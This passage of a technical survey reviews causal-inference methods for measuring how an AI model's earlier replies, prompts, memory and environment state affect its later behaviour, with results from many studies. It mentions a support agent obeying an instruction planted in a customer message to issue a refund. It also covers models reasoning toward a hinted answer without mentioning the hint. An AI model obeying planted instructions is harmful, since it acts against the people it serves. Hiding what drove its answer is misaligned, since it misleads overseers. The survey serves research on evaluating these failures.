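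If a transplanted history has lost the model's hidden reasoning, comparing it with an untouched run would mix the effect of the history with the effect of losing the reasoning. It is fairer to copy both histories into new conversations, including the one that returns to its original prompt, so that both lose the reasoning. However, this comparison measures only the effect of the visible replies.

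Stored memory causes a different problem in a drift experiment, because a memory saved during a run with the prompt could affect the next run without it. This is the carryover that a crossover trial has to exclude. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) examine experiments in which people talk to chatbots about politics. To estimate the effect of a chatbot's instructions, they assume that its behaviour towards one person doesn't depend on its conversations with others. Memory, system updates and shared stores of retrieved text can all break this assumption. In their example, a chatbot learns which arguments work on people who distrust elections and uses them on later participants.

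The model may also read a different prompt from the one the researcher wrote. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, studied OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. By default, its developer interface had GPT-4 rewrite each request without telling the user. The researchers added an instruction to leave the text alone, which reduced the rewriting but did not stop it. DALL-E 3's advantage over its predecessor was 58% smaller for people whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote freely.

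Hidden text that never varies does little harm, because it is part of the system under study. If it varies with the prompt, the measured effect of the prompt includes the effect of those changes in the hidden text. If it changes between two sets of runs, the change can look like an effect of the prompt, so it is safer to run both conditions over the same period and in random order.

### Users who react

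Suppose a prompt tells a model to be blunt, and a blunt reply annoys the user, who writes a hostile message. That message is a result of the prompt and, like the prompt, influences both the model's next replies and its behaviour at turn 40. Statisticians call such a variable an intermediate confounder.

It causes the most trouble when a researcher wants to separate the influence of the model's own words from that of the user's reactions. This might mean combining the model's replies from a run without the prompt with the user's messages from a run with it. The replies and messages come from different worlds, but the user is the same person in both, and someone who is irritable in one is likely to be irritable in the other. Andrews and Didelez show that, for this reason, even a measured intermediate confounder breaks cross-world independence.

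Fresh and Shin illustrate the problem with the example of a therapist and an internet troll, both randomly assigned to an uncivil chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange and the troll escalates it, so the same assignment leads to very different conversations. Randomising the prompt identifies the effect of deploying one chatbot rather than another, but not the effect of a particular message, of incivility, or of the conversation as a whole. Similarly, if logged conversations with an early slip end in more drift than others, the slip may be the cause, or a pushy user may have caused both the slip and the drift.

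Drift is in one respect easier to study than Fresh and Shin's outcome, a person's opinion, which depends on that person's character as well as on what was said. The user's character affects a model's next reply only through the text, so an experimenter who fixes the whole text also controls for the user's character.

The simplest way to handle a user who reacts to the model's replies is to use the same recorded or scripted user messages in every run. This removes the intermediate confounder, so the mediation formula applies. The resulting direct and indirect effects describe a user who would say the same things whatever the model replied, so they leave out any influence through the user's reactions. Fixed messages may also stop making sense. For example, if the scripted message is "yes, the second one" and the model has offered no options, its confused reply may be counted as drift.

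Alternatively, another model can play the user and respond to each new reply. Comparing two complete runs, one with each prompt, then gives the total effect, including the user's reactions, but only for users who behave like the simulated one. This method doesn't supply the mixed combinations, because if a researcher fixes the replies from an earlier run and lets the simulated user respond to them afresh, the next fixed reply will answer the user's old message instead of the new one. A simulated user is more useful after a transplant, when it can show how the conversation continues.

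Counting the user's messages as part of the mediator avoids this mismatch. Nguyen and colleagues note that researchers can treat several mediators as one block, which here is the whole transcript. A researcher can transplant all of it, or let a real person talk to the model without the prompt and add the prompt at turn 40. The direct effect is the prompt's influence on a model that reads this transcript. The indirect effect is the prompt's influence through the transcript, including through the user's annoyance. Both are natural effects and are identified if there are no hidden inputs. However, a researcher can't tell from them how much of the indirect effect comes from the model's own words.

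Interventional effects use a history drawn at random from similar conversations instead of the one a particular conversation would have had. Nguyen and colleagues explain that identifying these effects doesn't require cross-world independence, so it is possible even with an intermediate confounder. With such a confounder, interventional effects generally differ from the natural effects, which they otherwise equal, and need not add up to the total effect.

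Taken literally, this would mean inserting randomly drawn replies between the messages of a user who was answering different replies, and many of the transcripts would be nonsense. The approach works better for a feature of the history, such as how blunt the replies are. A researcher could rewrite the replies so that they are as blunt as those in a randomly chosen run without the prompt but still answer the user. This estimates the effect of a developer changing how blunt the replies are. Nabi and Benkeser caution that the size of an interventional effect depends on the distribution the researcher chooses, and that the effect may not describe how the treatment actually works.

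Fresh and Shin also suggest randomising closer to the variable being studied. The researcher stops a conversation at a chosen turn, picks the next message at random from several candidates and lets the conversation continue. When the outcome is the model's later behaviour, this gives the total effect of one reply, including any effect through the user's reaction. The result applies only to the kinds of conversation in which the researcher intervened.

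Treating the whole transcript as the mediator is the safest choice for a claim about how a prompt works, because it requires the fewest assumptions. A claim about the model's own words also requires keeping the user messages fixed, and it then applies only to users who don't react to what the model says.

### A replay experiment with people

An experiment that Jahani and colleagues ran in December 2023 shows how much people's reactions can matter. The treatment was the image generator, and the mediator was what people typed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting, and analysed results from 1,893 of them. Each participant saw a target image and tried at least ten times to reproduce it. For each prompt, the researchers generated ten images and averaged their similarity to the target. They measured similarity using CLIP, a neural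 network that represents the content of images as lists of numbers.

Prompts from DALL-E 3 users scored .0164 higher than those from DALL-E 2 users, a difference of about .19 standard deviations. The DALL-E 3 users' prompts were also 24% longer. To separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the generator, the researchers ran both groups' prompts through both generators. They reran every prompt in the same period, several weeks later, so that changes in the generators over time could not distort the comparison.

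The DALL-E 2 users' prompts scored .0084 higher on DALL-E 3 than on DALL-E 2, about 51% of the total. Replacing them with the DALL-E 3 users' prompts added another .0079, or about 48%. This is the direct-indirect split, which changes the model before the prompts. The indirect-direct split changes the prompts first. On DALL-E 2, the DALL-E 3 users' prompts scored only .0020 higher than the DALL-E 2 users' own, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .56). By that measure, people's adaptation accounts for about 12% of the total, so the "half and half" result depends on the order of the split. This dependence suggests an interaction, in which more detailed prompts help mainly when the generator can follow them.

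The replay was possible because the generators kept no memory of earlier attempts, so a prompt's result didn't depend on the images that had led somebody to write it. Chat messages usually depend on earlier ones. Sending "make it shorter" to another model is useless without the text it refers to, so a similar experiment on conversations has to include the whole transcript.

### What an agent reads and what it has changed

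Tools respond to an agent's actions, as users do, but they also change things outside the transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, separate the history an agent reads from the state of its environment, such as files and databases. They also consider the state of the running program, including its position in its random number stream.

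Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake at step 12. A researcher edits the transcript so that the deletion never happened, but leaves the file deleted. When the agent tries to open the file, it gets an error. Its next actions show how it handles a contradiction, not how it would have behaved without the mistake. No ordinary run would produce this combination of transcript and files, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp call "off-support". To measure the full effect of the mistake, the researcher has to restart from before step 12 or restore the file as well as editing the transcript.

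Editing only the history makes sense when the world would be the same either way, for example if the agent wrote down a false conclusion but hadn't yet acted on it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call the result a "controlled direct effect" of what the agent is shown. It is a history effect at a fixed prompt, with the environment also held fixed. The controlled direct effect defined earlier instead compares two prompts after the same history.

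The environment can have a large effect by itself. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE*, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the testers reset the code to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when the code carried over from earlier stages. Somebody who read only the transcripts could easily blame failures caused by broken code on the agents' memory of their mistakes.

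### Checking that a restored run matches the original

To change an agent's history halfway through a run, a researcher must first restore everything else. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether snapshots, or saved copies of a run, do this. They used a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and a fixed script, rather than a language model, chose the actions. They compared the continuations from 24 saved states with those of the original runs.

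| How the researchers continued the run | States that differed from the original, tools failing 5% of the time | States that differed from the original, tools failing 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| New run from the start with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored, program given the same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
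| Snapshot restored with the random stream's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The researchers also restored five identical copies of each snapshot, and these agreed with one another in all 24 states. Comparing only the copies would therefore have revealed no problem. The copies agreed because each began at the start of the same random stream, whereas the original run had already used part of it. Once the researchers restored the stream's position, every continuation matched the original.

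The final grade did not differ in any condition, because the script retried each failed tool until it worked. Checking only the final grade would therefore have missed the mismatch. A language model might respond differently to a failed tool, for instance by changing its plan, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure this.

Restoring can also fail without an error message. In another environment, AppWorld, the researchers replaced the database files with saved versions, but the program kept using copies it held in memory. Only a comparison of the restored contents revealed the fault.

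### Exact replay and equal distributions

A restored run can match the original in two senses. It can be an exact replay, in which the same events happen in the same order. Or it can have the same distribution as the original, so that each possible course of events is as probable as before, but two runs may differ.

To estimate average effects, the random draws in different runs need only come from the same distribution. The total, direct and indirect effects, the controlled direct effect and the history effect are all differences between averages, so a researcher can estimate them from many runs with independent draws. In the tool-failure experiment, restoring the snapshot with a new seed each time would be enough, because tools would still fail at the same rate. Five copies with the same seed would not be enough, because they would amount to one run counted five times, and their perfect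 agreement would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

Answering a question about a single run requires an exact replay, with the same random draws in the original and the altered version. In the first worked example, the prompt raises compliance at turn 40 from 10% to 70%. But the share of runs in which the prompt turns failure into success could be anywhere from 60% to 70%, and no number of independent runs can narrow that range. The share is 60% if every run that complies without the prompt would also comply with it, and 70% if none would.

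Reusing the random draws is harder once the text has changed, because the model gives the possible tokens new probabilities. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) both use the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. A researcher can keep those random numbers, change the text, and generate what the same run would have produced. The second paper also infers suitable random numbers for text whose original draws nobody saved. However, two sampling methods can give every token the same probability and still lead to different answers about what a particular run would have produced, so the result depends partly on the method.

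Users of a commercial model may not be able to reproduce a run exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and the text differed in all four comparisons. A system they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. The hosted test was very small, and the service may have ignored the seed.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) works with averages instead. The software takes a failed agent run, keeps the steps before a chosen point, resamples the step at that point and lets the agent continue many times. It then compares the rate of bad outcomes with the original result. It can also replace an action, a tool's output, the history or the model, and it reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions.

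In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Redrawing the confirmation doesn't change the outcome, because the refund has already been issued. Redrawing the look-up may change the outcome, but only because the agent then makes the decision again too. Shah therefore places the cause at the last step where redrawing still makes a detectable difference.

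This rule can't handle a failure that needs two mistakes, so Shah also divides responsibility among the steps by averaging each step's contribution over different combinations of redrawn steps. In an artificial test where two steps had to go wrong together, the method attributed .44 and .45 of a total effect of .91 to those steps, and almost nothing to an irrelevant step. Shah validated the software only on artificial cases with known answers, and its demonstrations use simulated tools.

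The same complication arises in conversations. If a researcher redraws the reply at turn 3 and lets the model continue to turn 40, the difference at turn 40 is the total effect of that reply, including its effect through the later replies it changed. Shah writes that isolating a step's direct effect would require the same random numbers in each branch, which is hard once the texts diverge. A researcher can measure the average direct effect with less computation, and without matching random numbers, by changing the reply at turn 3, keeping the recorded replies from turns 4 to 39 and generating only the reply at turn 40. However, some of the recorded replies may then no longer follow from what comes before them.

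## Replacing the model's earlier replies while keeping the prompt

Replacing all of the model's earlier replies at once avoids some of the contradictions that come from changing only one, and it needs only one recorded conversation:

1. Record a conversation.
2. Keep the system prompt and the user's messages exactly as they were.
3. Replace the model's earlier replies with other text.
4. Have the model write its last reply again, several times.
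5. Do the same with the original history and compare the average scores.

The last step is easy to skip because the recording already contains a last reply, but that reply is a single random draw. If a researcher selects conversations that went badly, second attempts will usually go better on average even when nothing has changed.

The result is a history effect at a fixed prompt, HE(x; m, m′), for a user who doesn't react to the changes. The replacement is m and the original history is m′, so a positive value means the model does better without its original replies. All the methods below estimate effects of this kind rather than indirect effects, although some change other things too. Most also measure how well a model does a task rather than how well it follows a system prompt.

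### What to put in place of the replies

Researchers have tried several replacements, and each one changes more than the content of the replies.

| Replacement | What changes | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the replies out | Content, length and the alternation of turns | The shorter text, or user messages that refer to missing replies |
| A short placeholder, such as "Acknowledged" | Content and length | The shorter text, or imitation of the terse placeholder |
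| Filler of the same length | Content | The model's reaction to text that makes no sense there |
| A one-sentence summary | Detail, wording and length | The shorter text, or errors that the summary left out |
| Answers with a chosen error rate | The share of wrong answers | Differences between the inserted errors and the model's own |

Replacing earlier replies with a placeholder might help just by shortening the conversation, so experiments need a separate control for length. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work by Du and colleagues in which longer inputs lowered performance even when the added material was whitespace or masked tokens.

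Filler preserves the length of the history, but the model may react to it, which a neutral history should avoid. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's replies with unrelated passages, the model in one case apologised, saying that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

Even a bland sentence may affect a model's behaviour. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, added a note with no useful information to the histories of AI agents. On one benchmark the note changed the score by 0.4 percentage points, which could be chance. On another it raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5 by 6.7 points. It is therefore safer to test whether a replacement text is neutral than to assume it is, and safer still to use two replacements with different flaws and check whether the results agree.

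### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Much of the evidence comes from conversations designed by Laban and Hayashi (2025) in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split instructions from standard tests into pieces, or "shards", which a simulated user reveals one at a time. In one example, the user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The correct answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three, and that answer stays in the conversation.

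Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower with sharded instructions than with the whole instruction at once. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times, so they could also see how much the results varied. A model's score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between good runs and bad ones (the 10th percentile) more than doubled. The models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in a single message, so the wording of the pieces caused little of the drop.

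The researchers think that models answer too early and then rely too heavily on those answers. But sharding also scatters the information over many messages, which could be harmful even if the model had said nothing. A further test, on four of the tasks, deals with part of this problem by having the user restate every piece in a final message:

| Model | Sharded conversation | Sharded, then everything restated | The same pieces as a single message |
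|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 90.9 |

Restating the task recovered about half of the loss. The restatement gave the model all the information in one place, so the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points must come from the earlier conversation. That conversation includes the user's scattered messages and the extra length as well as the model's replies.

### A small average made of large effects

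*What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, published in September 2026, isolates the effect of the model's earlier replies. It uses 627 sharded instructions from the same six families of task: function calls, code, database queries, maths, captions for tables, and summaries. It tests GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. All five models did worse when the task arrived in pieces, by .137 to .224 on a scale from 0 to 1.

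The researchers then replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", replayed the recorded user messages and had the same model write the last reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from .550 to .577. The gain of .027 (95% confidence interval .013 to .041) is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of the average loss from sharding.

To check whether the shorter text explained the gain, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" in 264 conversations until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In this smaller sample, the short placeholder raised scores by .069 and the length-matched one by .068. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −.039 to .035, so length might still matter a little, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. However, the replacements matched the original replies in words rather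 than tokens, and a long string of one repeated word is itself unusual.

The average of .027 hides much larger differences between tasks. Removing the replies raised scores for function calls by .223 and lowered scores for code by .133. The paper doesn't establish why. A model may be able to build on a draft function, whereas it may only repeat an early function call with guessed details. Alternatively, a run of bare acknowledgements may make a model less likely to write out a full program. Results also varied by model. DeepSeek V3.2's scores fell by .149 on average, while the other four models' scores rose.

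Individual outcomes also changed in both directions. Of the 1,924 conversations with a right-or-wrong outcome, 595 had originally failed and 1,329 had succeeded. With the placeholder, 303 of the failures (50.9%) became successes and 195 of the successes (14.7%) became failures. The outcome changed in 498 conversations (26%), but the net gain was only 108 successes (5.6% of all 1,924 conversations).

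The average also depends on how often the model fails with its original history. Suppose the placeholder always turned 50.9% of failures into successes and 14.7% of successes into failures. On a hard test where half of all conversations had failed, it would have raised the success rate by 18 percentage points. On an easier test where only a tenth had failed, it would have lowered the rate by 8 points.

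Some of these changes are probably noise. The study compared each new reply with the one originally recorded, so a failure that would have become a success on a second attempt anyway counts as a rescue. The researchers reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's choices, to zero. Laban and Hayashi found a gap of around 30 points between good and bad runs of sharded conversations even with the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user.

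### Editing one reply at a time

Replacing the whole history doesn't show which replies mattered. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* therefore includes a second experiment, Turn Surgery, which replaces one reply with "Acknowledged" and has the model write all the later replies again. This measures the total effect of that reply with the user's messages held fixed.

The researchers chose 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse with the sharded instruction than with the full one. They edited every earlier reply in turn, which gave 1,440 usable results. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit improved the final score, and in two thirds of those, more than one did. Averaged over conversations, though, an edit left the score unchanged at 57.6% of positions, raised it at 31.5% and lowered it at 10.8%.

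Late replies were not consistently more influential than early ones. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no correlation with the effect of editing it (−.005). A rule such as "keep the latest replies and discard the rest" would therefore not reliably remove the harmful ones.

The 63.7% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. For function calls, code, database queries and maths, the researchers selected only conversations that had failed, so scores started at zero and an edit could not lower them. Each conversation also had about six chances to improve. If simply rerunning a failed conversation produced a success 10% of the time, six independent reruns would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations. Among the conversations with a right-or-wrong outcome, 48.4% had at least one edit that turned failure into success. These results don't show whether the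 true rerun rate is as high as 10%, so unedited reruns are needed for comparison. The share of positions where an edit helped, 31.5%, is a better guide because it doesn't rise with the number of attempts.

The researchers took 60 conversations, chose the edit with the largest effect in each, and reran it twice. In 43 of them (71.7%), all three runs had the same outcome, whether the edit helped, hurt or did nothing. Some disagreement was to be expected, because large effects are more likely than small ones to be partly due to chance. Still, a developer who deleted a reply because of one such test would sometimes be acting on a chance result.

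The researchers also looked inside Qwen3-14B for a sign of influential replies. Helpful edits changed the model's internal activity at later user messages slightly more than ineffective edits did. But no internal measure identified the influential replies across all the tasks.

### What real conversations need from their history

Every message in a sharded task adds to the same problem, but people often change the subject in real conversations. Huang and colleagues used 350 real conversations, each with 5 to 10 exchanges, from the public collections WildChat and ShareLM. GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models answered each user message after the first, once with the full history and once with each of four reduced versions.

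GPT-5 judged each pair of answers on quality and on staying on topic, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie for each criterion. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on topic.

| What the model read before the latest message | Models with comparable quality | Models that stayed on topic comparably well |
|---|---|---|
| Every user message, with each reply cut to one sentence | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
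| Only the previous user message and reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Every user message, with "[Response provided]" for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is defined loosely here and includes cases where the full history won more often, provided that the two confidence intervals were no more than 10 percentage points apart. Even so, removing most of the history evidently did little harm, as long as the gist of the earlier replies or the latest exchange was kept.

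One reason is that many messages don't depend on the history. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the user's later messages, and 36.4% were new requests that made sense by themselves. Responses to these were about equally good with the placeholder and with the full history. The full history helped most with follow-up messages, particularly when the user referred to something in an earlier reply.

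The model sometimes did better with summaries of its earlier replies than with the full text. In one conversation, the user first asked for a function that splits a table of texts into segments, and later for a different function that works on a single text. With the full history, the model largely rewrote the first function and never produced the second. With summaries, it wrote the second function. The summary mentioned that the model had written some code but left out the code itself. Replies written after summaries were also about 25% shorter.

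Some of these comparisons change more than the model's replies. Keeping only the last exchange also removes earlier user messages. The placeholder version added a system prompt that explained the placeholders and told the model to focus only on the user's latest message. The full-history version had no system prompt, so comparing the two mixes the effect of the prompt with the effect of changing the history. The judge also read the original replies, which could have made it favour answers that fitted them. When the researchers showed it only the user's messages, the placeholder version often did about as well as the full history.

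Another limitation of the main experiment is that the stored replies usually came from other models. The WildChat conversations were with GPT-4 models, and the ShareLM ones were with ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. When Qwen3-4B answered with the "full history", the earlier replies in its context were therefore a stronger model's.

The researchers therefore ran a version in which each model's history contained its own replies. Two of the small models, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, now did better with the placeholder than with the full history. For Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, removing the replies still lowered quality overall. A small model's own replies may be worse than GPT-4's, so removing them does less harm, though whether authorship matters apart from quality is a separate question.

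Maths problems provided a check that didn't need a judge. Each model read its own earlier replies on 103 sharded problems, and replacing those replies with the placeholder recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the problems that this corrected, the model had invented a detail early on and reasoned from it.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether long text alone causes harmful carry-over. They took 96 GPT-5.2 replies in which an automated judge had found an ignored instruction, unsuitable code or a false fact carried over from earlier. They replaced the earlier replies with Wikipedia passages or random code of the same length and had the model answer again. The judge found no carry-over in any of the 96 new answers. This is good evidence that length alone was not responsible, but the result is unsurprising because the earlier mistakes were no longer there to carry over. Some of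 the 96 problems might also have disappeared if the model had answered again with the original history.

### Separating a model's errors from the length of the conversation

Replacing a reply with neutral text removes its facts, style, reasoning and mistakes all at once. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, changed only the mistakes. They gave models a list of 100 common words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the user supplied a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total and give the new total.

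Models often fail long tasks like this even if their history has no influence. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues therefore scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the conversation went on, so a constant error rate can't fully explain the failures.

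The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, some of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Let A₁ be the accuracy at turn 1, and let A₁₀₀(e) be the accuracy at turn 100 when a share e of the earlier answers is wrong. The total loss then splits into two parts:

A₁ − A₁₀₀(e) = [A₁ − A₁₀₀(0)] + [A₁₀₀(0) − A₁₀₀(e)].

The first part is the drop in accuracy that remains when every earlier answer is correct, which the researchers attribute to the long context. The second is the further drop caused by wrong answers, which they call self-conditioning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy is .98 at turn 1, .90 at turn 100 after a perfect history, and .60 at turn 100 after a history with half the answers wrong. The long context then lowers accuracy by .08, and the errors lower it by another .30.

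Sinha and colleagues found both kinds of loss, and model size affected them differently. Larger models lost less accuracy as conversations grew longer. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But these models still became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models may be better at continuing any pattern in the conversation, including a pattern of mistakes.

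Reasoning made a bigger difference. When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest two explanations. Training rewarded these models for correct answers, which may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to their old answers.

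Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still became less accurate as errors accumulated. In that test, however, the history included computer-written reasoning for every earlier turn. The Gemma and Qwen3 tests therefore differed both in what the models read and in how developers had trained them.

This experiment gives unusually clear evidence that mistakes in a history cause more mistakes, because only the wrong answers vary. The "long context" part is less cleanly isolated, because it combines the effect of length with any effect of the user's 99 earlier words and the model's 99 correct answers. The inserted errors may also differ from a model's natural ones, which could come in clusters or resemble one another.

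The frequency of the problem in ordinary work is harder to estimate. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three tests of AI agents and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. They did not edit and rerun those transcripts, so the agents may have repeated mistakes because the tasks were hard rather than because they could see their earlier attempts.

### Recognising a mistake may not be enough

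*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can ignore an earlier answer if it can tell that the answer is wrong. The study used 11 reasoning models and eight kinds of problem in maths, science, code and puzzles, but tested the commercial models only on maths. Each model solved the problems from scratch, then again after reading one or two incorrect solutions, which it was told to check first. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points.

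The effect was much smaller in the strongest models. With one wrong solution, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on one set of competition problems and hardly changed on another. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, lost more than half its accuracy on all four maths sets. Each set contained 10 to 21 problems, which the researchers chose to be neither trivial nor impossible, and each model tried every problem 16 times.

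Telling the models outright that the solution was wrong, and warning them not to copy it, did not restore their accuracy on most tests. Cheng and colleagues then looked only at attempts in which the model had itself correctly judged the solution to be wrong. The results for GPT-OSS-20B, on problems from the AIME and HMMT competitions, were as follows:

| Condition | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
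|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier solution | 52% | 52% | 40% | 59% |
| One wrong solution | 18% | 19% | 13% | 21% |
| One wrong solution, which the model correctly rejected | 29% | 43% | 16% | 34% |

The last row probably overstates how well the model recovers, because it is likely to spot errors more often in problems it finds easy. Even there, it did worse than when it started without an earlier solution. Two Nemotron models from Nvidia recovered better, coming close to their original accuracy after rejecting the wrong solution and sometimes exceeding it.

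In the Game of 24, the player has to combine four numbers using arithmetic to make 24. The researchers compared the structure of each answer with that of a wrong solution by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. After reading the wrong solution, models produced answers that were closer to it in structure than the answers they wrote from scratch, even when the prompt had told them the solution was wrong.

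These findings seem to conflict with the Qwen3 result, where reasoning removed the influence of earlier errors, but the tasks are different. In the adding task, an old answer is just a number and the next step is easy, whereas in *Contextual Drag* the model reads a whole line of argument about the same problem it has to solve. Reasoning may protect a model from a wrong result more easily than from a plausible wrong method.

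Most of the wrong solutions came from whichever three open models did best on the task, so the main experiment measures the effect of errors in the context, regardless of which model made them. In one test that used a model's own attempts, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its previous answer, and its accuracy declined from round to round, but taking the most common of several independent answers steadily improved accuracy.

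### Correcting the history of an agent

A researcher can also replace a mistake with the correct answer. For an agent, the result depends on how the history presents the answer and on whether the mistake has already had consequences. Pakhomov and colleagues saved 319 states in which an agent had entered a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan. They left the grid unchanged, edited the history and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They counted how many of the next two or three unsolved squares ended up correct.

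In one version, a note in the user's role pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value. The share of correct squares rose to 66%, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. In another version, the agent's own earlier action appeared to have entered the correct value, although the grid still held the wrong one. The share fell to 44%, from 50% with the unedited history. If the models had simply copied values from the history, the second edit should have helped too. Most of the loss was on other squares, which can't be explained by the models treating the edited square as finished. The edits also differed in who seemed to be speaking and in whether they indicated that work remained, so the result can't be attributed to truthfulness alone.

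In a second experiment, an agent had just tried to change a database in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The researchers varied whether the history reported success or failure and, separately, whether the change had really happened. Reporting success instead of failure lowered the task completion rate from 45% to 28% when the change had not happened, and raised it from 38% to 49% when it had.

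## Crossing prompts with histories

The four-way layout of the AppWorld experiment can also measure a prompt's direct and indirect effects if the system prompt replaces the database state as the variable. Replacing replies under a single prompt cannot do this, because it doesn't show how the model would respond to the same history under a different prompt.

Each combination of a prompt and a kind of history is a cell, and Y(1,M(0)) and Y(0,M(1)) are the mixed cells. To fill all four:

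1. Choose two prompts, a set of scripted user conversations, and several cut points, such as just before replies 5, 10, 20 and 40.
2. Run the model through the scripts many times under each prompt, with fresh random draws, and save the histories.
3. At each cut point, shorten every history to the exchanges before that point and place a copy after each of the two prompts, in new conversations.
4. Add the next scripted user message and generate one or more continuations of each copy.
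5. Shuffle the continuations and have them scored by someone who doesn't know which cell they came from.
6. Average the scores for each history, then average over histories, and calculate the effects at each cut point.

A single run to turn 40 can be cut at any earlier turn to give a shorter history, so measuring the effects at several points in a conversation takes little more work than measuring them once. The scorer should see only the new reply and the latest user message, which is the same in every cell. A scorer who has just read thirty curt replies could guess which cell the new reply came from, or grade another curt reply leniently because it matches the earlier ones.

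Published studies rarely fill all four cells. Goal-reversal tests, which give an agent a new goal partway through a run, fill only one mixed cell. Paul and colleagues filled three in their study of reasoning.

### Moving reasoning to a question without the hint

Researchers have developed this design furthest for the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The treatment is a hint in the question, the mediator is the reasoning, and the outcome is the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and found 40 questions on which the hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more common.

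For each question, the researchers picked one piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it off after each sentence in turn, added the opening part to the unhinted question, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often when more of the original reasoning was included. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it.

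The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the biased text then steers the answer even after the hint is removed. Consistent with this, the word "Wait", which often signals a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint.

The curves show how the influence builds up, but their height does not measure the hint's indirect effect, because the researchers chose reasoning that had ended in the hinted answer. In an invented example, the model answers B 20% of the time without the hint and 50% with it. Reasoning chosen because it ended in B might lead the unhinted model to answer B 95% of the time, an increase of 75 points, although the hint's total effect is only 30 points. To estimate the indirect effect, a researcher would have to transplant a random sample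 of all the hinted reasoning, including the half that ended in other answers. Transplanting unhinted reasoning that ended in B would also help. If its curve rose just as gradually, the gradual rise would reflect reasoning in general rather than hints.

### Natural effects of unmentioned hints

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava swapped whole pieces of reasoning to estimate natural direct and indirect effects. Like Pearl, they measured both effects from the untreated state, which here was the unhinted question with its own reasoning. Their outcome was the probability the model assigned to the hinted answer, which they could read directly from the model without sampling many answers.

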